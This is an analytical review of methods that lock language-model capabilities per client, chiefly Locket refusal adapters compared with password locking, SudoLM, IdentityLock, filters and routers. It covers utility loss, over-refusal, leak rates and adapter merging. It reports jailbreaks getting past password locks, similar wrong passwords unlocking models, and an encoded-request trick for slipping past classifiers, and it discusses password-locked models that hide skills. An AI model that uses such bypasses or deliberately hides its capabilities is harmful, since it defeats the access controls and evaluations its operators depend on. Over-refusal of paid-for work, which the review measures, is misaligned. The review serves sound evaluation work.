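A violation rate of 0.007 does not mean that 0.7% of replies leaked something, because a reply could reveal a restricted fact in other words without being counted, while a refusal that named the restricted subject would be counted. The three models scored only 0.025 to 0.047 with no access rules in the prompt, so a figure below 0.01 is a smaller improvement than it may appear. The satisfaction score is an imperfect measure of over-refusal, since it falls for poor answers as well as for wrongful refusals. Reporting both numbers is still useful. On Gemma, Zhang and colleagues cut the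 violation rate from 0.033 to 0.005, but satisfaction with permitted requests fell by six percentage points, which the violation rate alone would not show.

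## Measuring usefulness on unlocked tasks

A lock on mathematics should not make the model worse at unlocked tasks, such as writing SQL queries for a client. To check for this, a tester runs the model on each unlocked task with and without the lock and compares the scores. The questions, prompt wording, scoring program and decoding (the rule for choosing each next word) must stay the same in both runs.

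Such details can change a score as much as a lock does. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, complain that developers often produce their MMLU scores in inconsistent ways, which makes the scores hard to compare. Their leaderboard gives every model the same simple prompts and publishes the raw replies. The length limit on replies also matters. Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, a ready-made version of the exam, by default allows 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) when the model isn't meant to reason first, so a model that opens with a sentence of explanation could run out of room before it names an option.

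A tester can't borrow a baseline from another source. In the Locket paper, DeepSeek-7B-Math scores 0.23 on summaries with no lock. On FriendliAI's page for the mathematics adapter, it scores 0.28 with no lock and 0.27 with mathematics locked. The lock lowers the score by 0.01 against the page's own baseline, but would seem to raise it by 0.04 against the paper's.

He et al. measured their own baselines. Sampling randomness had little effect on the unlocked scores, which stayed within about two points of the baseline even across ten runs at temperature 1.

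### Locket's results with one lock

In the grid below, each row is a test and each column after the baseline is a lock.

| Model | Test | Baseline | Mathematics locked | SQL locked | Summaries locked | General knowledge locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Math | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Math | SQL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Math | Summaries | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
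| DeepSeek-7B-Math | General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Coder | SQL | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SQL | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

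Each column shows how one lock affects a client's other work, and each row shows which locks harm a given capability. The zeros are scores on the locked tasks. Of the 27 scores on unlocked tasks, 11 are above the baseline, 12 equal it and 4 are below it. Scores on unlocked tasks rise by about half a point on average, but this doesn't help a client who needs a skill that got worse.

He and colleagues colour a score green if it matches or beats the baseline, yellow if it is within 5% below it, and red if it is lower than that. Of the scores, 23 are green, three are yellow and one is red. The 5% must mean percentage points, because they colour DeepSeek-7B-Math's MMLU score yellow when locking SQL lowers it from 0.53 to 0.50, a drop of nearly 6% of the baseline. A gain of any size counts as green, so the colours flag only losses.

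### Points and proportions

The red score belongs to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which falls from 0.28 to 0.22 on mathematics when general knowledge is locked. That is six percentage points, and He and colleagues describe it as a 6% drop. As a share of the baseline it is much larger:

> relative loss = (0.28 − 0.22) / 0.28 ≈ 21%

A client who sends 100 problems gets 22 right answers instead of 28, losing about one in five of the unlocked model's right answers. Because both scores are rounded, the true loss could be from 5 to 7 percentage points, or 18% to 25% of the baseline. The "7%" in the paper's abstract is also in percentage points. It comes from locking both SQL and general knowledge in the same model, which lowers the mathematics score to 0.21, a quarter below its baseline.

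A five-point band is lenient on hard tasks. It would allow a 22% loss in DeepSeek-7B-Math's summary score but only a 5% loss in DeepSeek-7B-Coder's SQL score. Relative loss can also understate a change near the top of the scale. A fall from 0.96 to 0.91 is a loss of about 5%, but it more than doubles the distance from a perfect score.

Guessing on MMLU earns about 0.25, so a score of 0.53 is roughly 28 points above chance. A loss of three points is about 11% of that margin. Readers can calculate the figure they need if the tester reports the scores before and after locking and the number of questions.

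### Whether chance could explain the loss

If the test was small, the locked model might simply have had bad luck with the questions. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, each measured on n problems, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

> 1.96 × √( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / n )

He et al. list 5,000 test problems for MATH but don't state how many they scored for the grid. They used 1,000 random items from each dataset for their jailbreak tests and 100 from each test set to tune the locks. Because the grid's sample size is unstated, the table gives the margin of error for all three sizes.

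| Problems scored | 95% margin on the difference | Could chance explain six points? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±1.7 points | No |
| 1,000 | ±3.8 points | Very unlikely |
| 100 | ±12.0 points | Yes |

The loss can be distinguished from chance once the test has about 400 problems. The formula probably overstates the margin of error, because it treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems, whereas both versions of the model presumably answered the same ones. In that case, only problems whose result changed add to the noise. If the lock changed 8% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the margin on 1,000 problems would be ±1.9 points instead of ±3.8.

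By the same arithmetic, an unchanged score on 100 problems is compatible with a real loss of several points, and perhaps as many as 12. He and colleagues chose each lock's strength using samples of that size, so they could easily have missed a six-point loss at that stage.

The margins above don't account for chance in training. At two prompts per step, an adapter trains on only about 200 examples of the task it must refuse, and a different 200 might produce an adapter that does more damage or less. The ten runs at temperature 1 don't measure this variation because they varied only the replies. A tester could train five adapters for the same capability with different random seeds and report the spread in their scores.

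### Scores that went up

Some of the gains are nearly as large as the worst loss. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SQL score rises from 0.88 to 0.93 with summaries locked and to 0.92 with mathematics locked. Locking SQL raises that model's MMLU score by four points and DeepSeek-7B-Math's mathematics score by five. He et al. count all of these gains as successes and don't explain them.

The choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference between the averages of 0.88 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin of error on that 0.05 difference is at most ±0.007 if all 15,716 SQL items were scored, or ±0.026 if 1,000 were.

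Training a model to refuse summaries is unlikely to teach it SQL, but it could change the model's style. Rouge-1 penalises extra words. A correct eight-word query scores 1.00 by itself, 0.94 with one extra word and 0.89 with two. If the lock made Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a conversational model, slightly less wordy, its score would rise even if its queries were no better. Mathematics may have a similar weakness, because the scoring program has to find the final answer in the reply. A model that marks its answers more consistently would gain points without solving more problems.

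A tester could check the SQL answers by running each query on tables of sample data and comparing its result with the reference query's. Extra words in the reply would then not affect the score, provided the scoring program extracts the query first.

These gains make the small losses harder to interpret. If scores can rise by four or five points for reasons nobody has identified, a fall of two or three points is weak evidence for any particular cause. Better style can also hide a loss of skill. If tidier replies added five points and worse queries took away three, the score would still rise by two.

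At least one gain may not replicate. In the paper, the SQL lock added five points to DeepSeek-7B-Math's mathematics score and took three from its MMLU score. On the adapter's download page, He and colleagues report that with the same lock, mathematics stays at 0.42 and MMLU moves from 0.49 to 0.50.

### The mathematics questions inside MMLU

He and colleagues attribute the red score, and the smaller losses on MMLU when mathematics is locked, to interference from the exam's mathematics questions. With mathematics locked, MMLU falls by two percentage points on DeepSeek-7B-Math, by three on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by two on the four-bit Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from 0.81 to 0.79. If the fall on DeepSeek-7B-Math comes entirely from refused questions, and the model would otherwise have answered those questions at its average accuracy, the lock refuses about 4% of the exam, or about 530 of the 14,042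 questions.

If the provider counts exam mathematics as mathematics, those refusals are correct, and the tester should remove these questions from the utility test. He and colleagues did this for the page on the MMLU adapter. The page for the mathematics adapter has the same MMLU baseline of 0.49, so it probably uses the same reduced exam. The MMLU score on that page stays at 0.49 with the lock attached, as the interference explanation predicts.

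Interference in the other direction is clearly a fault, because the client whose score drops from 0.28 to 0.22 has paid for mathematics and lacks access only to general knowledge. If the cause is that the general-knowledge lock wrongly treats some MATH problems as exam questions, we would expect the model to refuse them. To lose six points this way, it would have to refuse about 21% of the problems, or some 1,070 out of 5,000, each time telling the client that they are "not authorized" to use what they bought.

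The lock might instead have damaged the model's reasoning, and the replies would then contain attempted solutions with more mistakes. The accuracy is the same in both cases. The provider could tell them apart by counting the replies that contain the fixed refusal sentence, and would then know what to repair.

Two results don't fit the explanation well. First, DeepSeek-7B-Math gains two points on mathematics under the general-knowledge lock, although the overlap between the datasets is the same as for Llama. Its specialisation in mathematics may protect it, but this is a guess. Second, locking SQL lowers DeepSeek-7B-Math's MMLU score by three points, more than locking mathematics does, and the exam's mathematics questions can't explain that drop. The SQL lock also doesn't show whether adversarial training lowers MMLU scores by itself, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct gains four points under the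 same lock.

He et al. argue that interference affects every locking method, not only theirs. They also distinguish it from forgetting, in which fine-tuning for one task overwrites the skills needed for another. Locket keeps the model frozen, so no skills are overwritten, but a client with the adapter attached still gets the lower score.

The proposed remedy, removing overlapping samples before training, should help with the general-knowledge lock, which trains on all of MMLU. It would do little for the mathematics lock, whose training problems come from MATH. MMLU's subject labels make its mathematics questions easy to remove, but questions in physics or economics can also require calculation.

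Retraining Llama's general-knowledge lock without the mathematics subjects would test whether overlap caused the loss. If it did, the mathematics score should return to about 0.28.

### What four task scores leave out

Clients ask a chatbot for much more than these four tasks. RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes a shift from testing basic knowledge and chat style in 2022 and 2023 to testing complete office tasks done inside real products. Locket's tests use only short tasks of the older kind, but small losses in accuracy add up over longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of 20-step jobs without a mistake, compared with about 54% at 97% per step. A single mistaken refusal could also stop the whole job.

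The four tests hardly measure how well the model writes. MMLU needs only a letter, MATH a final answer, and SQL one query. Summaries are prose, but Rouge-1, which scores them, ignores word order. If the SAMSum reference is "Amanda baked cookies and will bring Jerry some tomorrow", the reply "tomorrow Jerry and some cookies will Amanda bring baked" would get a perfect score.

A blind comparison can reveal a loss of quality. The tester sends everyday requests to the model with and without the lock, and a judge picks the better reply without knowing which version wrote it. If the lock does no harm, the judge should prefer the locked model about 50% of the time, give or take three percentage points over 1,000 pairs. A tester who has the weights can also compute the locked model's KL divergence from the frozen model on chats not used in training. This takes less work, but it measures only whether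 the replies have changed, not whether they are worse.

**Instruction following.** A client may ask for a reply in French, in under 50 words, or as a list of exactly four items. A program can check whether a reply meets such conditions, so a tester can send several hundred of these requests and compare the share that the model follows with and without the lock. Training on general chats may well protect this skill, but none of Locket's four scores would show a loss.

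**Mixed requests.** Suppose a client may use summaries but not mathematics, and asks for a summary of a chat between flatmates and each person's share of the bill. The definition of a lock doesn't cover such requests, so the provider has to choose beforehand between refusing everything and writing the summary without the sums. The tester can then write pairs of requests, one with the bill and one without. A model that refuses both is simply over-refusing. If it refuses only the one with the bill, the client loses a summary they paid for, and if it works out the shares, the lock has failed to block mathematics. Locket's adapters are trained to treat a complete refusal as the only right reply to a locked task, so a model using them may tend to refuse the whole request.

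**Subjects close to the locked one.** Among unlocked tasks, a mathematics lock is most likely to impair those that resemble mathematics, such as physics problems, statistics and household budgets. An average over MMLU can hide these losses. If accuracy on a subject with 150 questions fell from 0.53 to zero, the overall score would drop by only about half a percentage point. Mai and Liang report a score for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and Inspect Evals can run only chosen subjects.

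He and colleagues report a few such figures from a trial with more capabilities. With only mathematics locked on DeepSeek-7B-Math, scores in law and politics didn't change, psychology lost one point and history gained two, but philosophy fell from 0.49 to 0.45, twice the loss on MMLU as a whole. If their philosophy questions include formal logic, the lock may be treating its symbols as mathematics. The effect was larger when the locked and unlocked subjects came from the same exam. When they added a law lock to three others, history and psychology each fell by six points.

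Scores for single subjects are noisy. With 100 questions and a score near 0.50, the margin of error on the difference between the locked and unlocked scores can reach ±14 points, so only a severe loss would be detectable. If a tester compared all 57 subjects, about three would cross the usual 95% threshold by chance even if the lock had no effect. A tester would learn more by choosing a few subjects closely related to the locked capability in advance and writing several hundred new questions for each.

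## Comparing refusal adapters with password locking and other alternatives

A lock that makes a client's model score six points lower in mathematics may still be the best available, so a provider needs to know how other kinds of lock perform on the same tests. He and colleagues compared Locket with password locking, but they rejected system prompts, filters and routers without testing them, by argument alone.

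### Password locking as first built

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, weren't trying to control access. They wanted to know whether safety testers could rely on fine-tuning to bring out skills that a model has but doesn't show. For that they needed models with skills they had hidden themselves, so they trained each model on the same problems in two forms:

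> x → an answer from a weak model
>
> password + x + password → an answer from a strong model

For mathematics, the strong model was a fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B-Math and the weak one was Pythia-1B, which has about a seventh as many weights. Without the password, the resulting model attempts the problem instead of refusing, and usually gets it wrong, as Pythia-1B would.

The hidden skills were easy to recover with further training. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good solution often restored most of the lost performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Other researchers soon adapted password locking to control access, and by 2025 several groups were using secret strings to restrict medical knowledge, premium features and privately fine-tuned models.

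Access control has different requirements from a test of hidden skills. Greenblatt and colleagues noticed that the locking spread to kinds of problems they had left out of its training data. That did no harm in their experiments, but in a paid service it would be over-refusal. They also tried giving each domain its own password, as a provider selling capabilities separately would want. This made the lock worse, raising scores without the password and lowering scores with it.

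For their baseline, He and colleagues kept the password but replaced the weak answers with refusals. This makes sense for a service, because a model that imitated a weak one would give clients wrong answers without warning. It would also still score about 0.25 on MMLU by guessing, so it could never reach the 0.00 that counts as effective. He and colleagues checked the training on a validation set in which 20% of prompts had no password and 80% had a wrong one.

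### Password locking against Locket

With only mathematics locked on DeepSeek-7B-Math, both methods reduce the mathematics score to 0.00 and lower MMLU by about two points. The password lock also lowers the summary score by 12%. He et al. usually mean percentage points by such figures, in which case the score falls by roughly half, from 0.23 to about 0.11.

The difference is much larger on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with only mathematics locked.

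| Test | No lock | Password locking | Locket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SQL | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| General knowledge | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

An MMLU score of 0.06, well below chance, means the password-locked model has stopped giving readable answers to most exam questions. The same thing happens on DeepSeek-7B-Coder, where a password lock on mathematics lowers the SQL score from 0.96 to 0.01. A client who had paid for everything except mathematics would get little from Llama besides summaries.

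On DeepSeek-7B-Math, the password lock fails in the opposite way once it has to cover several capabilities. The next table also includes a variant with circuit breaking, which He and colleagues take from a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues. Circuit breaking fine-tunes the model so that its activations on forbidden requests move away from those that lead to an answer, which is meant to make locked skills harder to recover. The two-lock setting covers mathematics and SQL, and the three-lock setting adds summarization.

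| Test | No lock | Password, two locks | Password, three locks | Circuit breaking, mathematics only | Circuit breaking, two locks | Circuit breaking, three locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.35 (locked) | 0.26 (locked) | 0.00 (locked) | 0.38 (locked) | 0.20 (locked) |
| SQL | 0.93 | 0.00 (locked) | 0.00 (locked) | 0.93 | 0.47 (locked) | 0.05 (locked) |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.12 (locked) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.50 (locked) |
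| General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

With password locking, adding an SQL lock raises the mathematics score from 0.00 to 0.35, so a client denied both capabilities still gets most of the mathematics. Locket scores 0.00 on every locked task in these sets. Circuit breaking doesn't fix the password lock. With two locks, neither capability stays locked, and even when only mathematics is locked, circuit breaking lowers the MMLU score by 15 points.

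Some "locked" models score higher on summarization than the unlocked model. DeepSeek-7B-Math reaches 0.50 with circuit breaking, and Llama reaches 0.51 with three password locks, against a baseline of 0.32. Password locking also trains the model on good answers to prompts that contain the password. The model probably learned SAMSum's terse style from those examples but did not learn to refuse when the password is missing.

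He and colleagues suggest the cause is catastrophic forgetting, where training the model to refuse one task overwrites what it learned about another. That would fit if they trained the locks in sequence, with SQL after mathematics, but they don't state the order or whether they mixed the examples for all the locks into a single run. If they trained in sequence, mixing the data would be an obvious fix to try before giving up on password locking.

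Jailbreaks also got past the password locks in 12% to 97% of attempts, depending on the attack, the model and the task. Greenblatt and colleagues had already cautioned that they made no special effort to make their models resistant to jailbreaks.

### Is the baseline a fair one?

He and colleagues credit Locket's better utility to its frozen weights, because password locking updates the whole model's weights. But the two methods differ in other ways. Locket's training perturbs the activations and uses general chats to keep the adapted model close to the original. He and colleagues mention no such chats for the password-locking baseline.

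Missing chats could explain the collapse on Llama even if frozen weights play no part. If the model sees only mathematics problems during training, answered with the password and refused without it, the examples fit "refuse mathematics without the password" and "refuse everything without the password" equally well. Locket's chats favour the narrower rule because they are requests that the model must keep answering.

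Some evidence suggests that a lock with a key can avoid the collapse. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse medical questions unless the prompt contained a secret key. The training data included ordinary questions that the model had to answer without the key. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the model scored 8.13 before locking and 7.91 afterwards without the key. A model that refused everything would have scored far lower. *SUDOLM* locked a different subject and used a different training method, so it isn't a direct test of He and colleagues' baseline. Still, its result makes the 0.01 on SQL and 0.06 on MMLU look more like the result of one training recipe than a property of password locking.

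Two more training runs would help separate the causes. One would train the password baseline as a rank-64 adapter on the frozen model, with the same chats as Locket. The other would fine-tune all of the model's weights with Locket's loss. If the second run preserved SQL and MMLU performance as well as Locket does, freezing the weights would not be what protects that performance.

The tuning was also uneven, because He and colleagues tuned a strength for each of Locket's lock sets but report no similar search for the baseline. They also don't report repeated training runs. The password-locked DeepSeek-7B-Math scores about 0.11 on summaries with mathematics locked, but 0.27 with both mathematics and SQL locked. It's hard to see why a second lock should improve summaries that much, and variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

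He and colleagues mark four earlier methods as failing to preserve utility, citing their own experiments. That verdict is too strong for methods that use different data and a different loss. One of the four, IdentityLock (discussed below), locks the entire model, so it leaves no unlocked capabilities to protect.

The most useful missing baseline is a single adapter trained on a whole lock set. To lock mathematics and SQL together, a developer would mix the two sets of training examples and train one adapter to refuse both, with no merging. He and colleagues decided against this design because m capabilities require 2ᵐ − 1 adapters, but testing it on a few capabilities would take little compute. Four capabilities need 15 adapters, each trained for 100 steps. At 120 million weights each, they would total 1.8 billion weights, about a quarter of the size of the 7B model. Comparing these adapters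 with merged ones would show how much performance, if any, is lost by merging.

The design may be practical, because a company would need 255 adapters for eight capabilities only if its clients bought every possible combination. A company with ten price plans would need at most ten adapters.

### Other locks that open with a key

Each group that has built a lock has measured success differently, so one group's "98%" can't be compared with another's "100%".

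In SudoLM, built by Liu and colleagues, the key is ten random tokens in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Besides medicine, they locked facts about fictitious authors. They taught the model the answers to a public collection of 4,000 questions about 200 such authors, then locked the answers to the 400 questions about 20 of them. Because these authors don't exist, the model can't have learned the answers anywhere else.

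Liu and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, a kind of average of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of answers that the user was entitled to, and recall is the share of permitted requests that the model answered. On the invented authors, the locked Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a precision of 98.88%, a recall of 95.30% and an F1 of 97.06%.

These figures conceal a sizeable leak. The scores that Liu and colleagues give for a model with no lock fit a test of 4,400 requests: 3,600 about unlocked authors, 400 about locked authors with the key, and the same 400 without it. The model should answer 4,000 of them and refuse 400. The number of leaks then follows from the two percentages:

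> permitted requests answered = 0.9530 × 4,000 = 3,812
>
> all requests answered = 3,812 / 0.9888 ≈ 3,855
>
> leaks = 3,855 − 3,812 = 43 of 400, or 11%

The same steps for each model give the following.

| Model | F1 (%) | Answered without the key | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 95.24 | 400 of 400 | 0 of 4,000 |
| Llama2-7B | 97.84 | about 69 of 400 | about 103 of 4,000 |
| Llama2-13B | 98.97 | about 5 of 400 | about 77 of 4,000 |
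| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97.06 | about 43 of 400 | about 188 of 4,000 |

A model with no lock gets an F1 above 95, because ten in eleven requests should be answered. Llama2-7B beats Llama-3-8B-Instruct on F1 even though it leaks more. The medical lock did much better, leaking under 1% on all three models by the same method. Liu and colleagues also tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths and report that the models refused every locked question in both scenarios. That is hard to reconcile with the leaks when there was no key, unless a wrong key triggers refusals more reliably than a missing one.

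Their utility tests also leave a result unexplained. MMLU includes medical subjects, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the medical lock scores 63.9 both with and without the key. Even if only 5% of the exam were medical, refusing those questions should lower the score by about three points. The lock may respond to a patient's message to a doctor but not to an exam question. Or the scoring program may, like many, only compare the probabilities of the four answer letters, in which case it could not detect a refusal.

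*IDENTITY LOCK* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk of leaked access credentials when a company fine-tunes a model through another firm's service. Its method, IdentityLock, adds the wake words "Hey! SylphicMind!" to 90% of the training prompts and pairs the other 10% with the response "Sorry, I don't know." After fine-tuning, the model should answer only prompts that begin with the wake words.

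They measure the pass rate with and without the wake words. They define a pass as a correct answer, but they can't have counted passes that way, because Llama-2-13B with ordinary fine-tuning gets only 24% of the questions right on one exam, MMCU, and still has a pass rate of 100%. The pass rate behaves like the share of questions the model doesn't refuse, which is more useful than a task score for testing a lock.

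Without the wake words, most pass rates are below 5%, and many are zero. Exceptions include 14% for GLM-4-9B-Chat on MMCU and 19% for GPT-4o mini, a commercial OpenAI model, on medical conversations. GPT-4o mini's pass rate on multiple-choice questions was only 1%, so testing it on those questions alone would have made its lock look nearly perfect.

Reporting both pass rate and accuracy also helps explain losses for authorised users. On one set of English exam questions, Mistral-7B scored 50.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 36.3% with IdentityLock and the right wake words. The locked model refused 16% of the questions. If it would otherwise have answered 50.7% of those correctly, refusals account for about 8 of the 14 points lost, and the rest came from additional wrong answers.

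A model can also accept the wrong password. When Su and colleagues used the ordinary word "Vivid" as the wake word, "Vibrant" unlocked the model every time and "Spark" did so for 33% of questions. The invented name was more secure, but "EtherealMind" still unlocked the model for 99.8% of questions. A program that compares two strings would reject every wrong password. A provider with a login system, such as He and colleagues assume, does not need the model to check credentials.

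*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* describes an unrelated method, LOCKET (in capitals), which keeps that check separate from writing the reply. Its small key-reading network chose the right adapter for all 3,922 held-out prompts, including ones with jailbreak templates and corrupted keys. The rest of the prompt can't affect this choice, because the network reads the model's activations only at the key's position, at the start of the prompt, and in these models later words can't affect earlier positions. A password-locked model, by contrast, works out its reply from the whole prompt, so other text can interfere with the password.

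A restricted adapter can leak personal data even when the routing selects it correctly. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* measures this leakage by having an attacker use the model to pick a hidden name out of 50 candidates. On court cases with Llama-3.2-3B, the attacker is right 46% of the time with the correct key and 12% without it, compared with 2% by chance. The routing made no errors, so the remaining leak comes from the restricted adapter.

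Its main measure of utility is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text. That suits a study of private documents, but it wouldn't reveal over-refusal, because a model can predict a text well and still refuse to answer a client's question.

### System prompts, routers and filters

A system prompt that tells the model to refuse mathematics is the lock that takes the least work to set up. It needs no training, and a provider can add a line for each capability the client lacks. He and colleagues dismiss the idea because adversarial prompts easily get round such instructions. That's a good reason not to depend on one, but it doesn't show how much better Locket is for clients who aren't trying to break in. Their test bed already includes such a prompt, the coding-only system prompt of DeepSeek-7B-Coder. They could easily have reported a baseline by scoring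 that prompt on the three tasks they skipped for this model.

A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models. He et al. argue that locking N capabilities this way would require 2ᴺ − 1 models, because each model must handle some capabilities and refuse the others. This is true only if the models do the refusing. A provider could instead run one specialised model per capability and have the router reject requests for models the client hasn't paid for, which takes N models. It could also run one strong model and send locked requests to a weaker one, much as Anthropic does with cybersecurity. The stronger objections to a router are that running several large models is expensive and that the router missorts some requests.

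He and colleagues make a similar argument against prompt filters, which are classifiers that read each request and block the forbidden ones. They say that a provider would have to train classifiers for numerous combinations of capabilities. But it could train one classifier gᵢ for each capability fᵢ, with gᵢ(x) = 1 if prompt x calls for that capability. For a client with lock set L, the rule is then

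> refuse x if gᵢ(x) = 1 for at least one capability fᵢ in L.

Filtering eight capabilities takes eight classifiers, rather than one for each of the 255 non-empty combinations, so the number of classifiers grows linearly, as the number of adapters does in Locket. Adding a capability means training one more classifier without changing the others. The combinatorial objection to filters therefore fails, and the comparison should include them.

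They have a clear advantage in utility. The model that answers a permitted request is exactly the original, so the reply can't get worse. Authorised clients lose only the requests that a classifier blocks by mistake. These mistakes add up across locks, but in a predictable way. If each of k classifiers wrongly flags a share a of permitted requests, independently of the others, the client loses

> 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

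of them. At a = 1%, that is about 3% with three locks and 7% with seven. Even if the errors aren't independent, the total can't exceed k × a. Merged adapters offer no such guarantee, so a tester has to measure each lock set.

Filters, like adapters, do not settle where a capability begins and ends. But they are easier to adjust, because the provider can change the score at which a classifier blocks a request without retraining anything.

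Classifiers can be inaccurate. In Almheiri and colleagues' tests of access by job role, RoBERTa Large granted more than half of the invalid requests. That task was harder than telling SQL from mathematics, because the same question could be allowed for one employee and forbidden for another. On He and colleagues' four datasets, crude rules might do well, since the SQL prompts, the four-option exam questions and the chats are easy to recognise by their layout. If a few such rules blocked every locked test item and nothing else, a score of 0.00 on those items would be weak evidence for any more elaborate method.

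SudoLM raises another objection to checks outside the model. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't account for permissions may mix public and restricted knowledge in a single reply, so a module that screens replies would have to reject the whole reply even when public knowledge was enough to answer. This objection applies more to filters on replies than to filters on prompts, and they don't measure how often the problem occurs. Outside checks also take time. A classifier has to run on every request, whereas Locket takes about one second to attach an adapter at login and, in He and colleagues' measurements, doesn't slow replies after that.

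An adapter may do better than a small classifier on disguised requests. Suppose a client writes a mathematics problem in a simple code and asks the model to decode and solve it. The classifier may not recognise the coded text as mathematics. A lock inside the model can still act once the model has decoded the problem, and Locket's training with disturbed activations might help it do so. A fair test would give both kinds of lock the same ordinary, reworded and disguised requests, and count leaks and wrongful refusals separately for each.

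## Merging locks and setting their strength

Prompt filters for different capabilities can run side by side without affecting one another, but refusal adapters interact because the service adds their corrections together inside one model. When He and colleagues combined adapters that each worked well alone, the model refused everything, including what the client had paid for. They solved this by limiting the strength of the summed corrections, so the provider has to choose a limit for each set of locks.

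### Why adding locks causes over-refusal

Each adapter supplies a correction, BA, to the same weight matrices. The most direct way to merge two adapters is to add their corrections:

> ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Locket merges locks with a method called CAT, for concatenation. It places B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacks A₁ on top of A₂. Multiplying the two larger matrices gives exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

Merging often fails because the adapters' corrections conflict. Cosine similarity measures how well two corrections align. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) lists several ways merging can go wrong. If the similarity is negative, the corrections partly cancel and performance on both tasks drops. If it is close to 1, the sum is about twice as large in the shared direction,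 which often harms general instruction following.

Refusal adapters are prone to the second problem because He and colleagues train all of them to produce the same sentence. The adapters for mathematics and SQL both have to push the model towards "Sorry", even though the subjects differ. *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (2026) describes the same effect in ordinary merging. Merging adds whatever the fine-tuned models have in common once for each model, so it can hurt performance even when the tasks don't conflict.

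A stronger push towards refusal can also affect requests that aren't locked, because refusal training tends to spill over. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests raised their defence rate above 90%, but the models also rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. The proposed explanation is that refusal spreads to prompts that the model processes similarly.

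Locket's KL term keeps this spillover small for each adapter. But He and colleagues train the adapters separately, so the loss never measures their combined effect. Suppose the frozen model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting its reply to a history question with "Sorry", and each adapter multiplies the odds by 100. With one adapter, the chance is about one in 10,000, which no client would notice. If the effects multiply, it is about one in 100 with two adapters and one in two with three.

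### How spectral clipping works

He and colleagues limit the merged adapter by its spectral norm. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and the new list may be longer or shorter than the old one in the geometric sense, depending on the input. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input:

> ‖ΔW‖₂ = the largest value of ‖ΔW x‖ / ‖x‖ over all non-zero inputs x

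A correction with a spectral norm of 2.0 can change the layer's output by a length of at most 2.0 when the input has length 1. He and colleagues find the norm using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and gives a stretching factor for each. The largest factor is the spectral norm.

The provider does part of the work once, before any client logs in. For each layer ℓ that the adapters correct, it

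1. computes the spectral norm of every adapter's correction;
2. takes the largest of these norms and multiplies it by the clipping scale τ, a number above 0 and at most 1:

> Clip_ℓ = τ × maxᵢ ‖ΔWᵢ‖₂

When a client logs in, the service then

3. adds the corrections for the capabilities that the client lacks;
4. compares the norm of the sum with Clip_ℓ and, if the sum is too strong, multiplies it by Clip_ℓ / ‖ΔW‖₂;
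5. adds the result to the frozen weights.

If two adapters have norms of 2.0 and 1.5 in some layer and τ is 0.8, the limit is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6. If the adapters are fully aligned, so that they respond to the same input and push the output the same way, their sum has a norm of 3.5. The service then multiplies the sum by 1.6 / 3.5, or about 0.46.

If the two locks act in unrelated directions, each responds to its own kind of input and changes the output in its own way, so no input gets the full effect of both. The sum then has a norm of 2.0, the larger of the two locks' norms, and the multiplier is 0.8. At τ = 1 the service wouldn't reduce the sum at all.

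Real refusal adapters probably fall between these extremes, because they should respond to different tasks but push towards the same refusal. If their inputs are unrelated and their outputs identical, the norm of their sum is √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5.

| Inputs the adapters respond to | Change in the output | Norm of the sum | Multiplier | First adapter afterwards | Second adapter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
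| Same | Same | 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Unrelated | Same | 2.5 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.20 |

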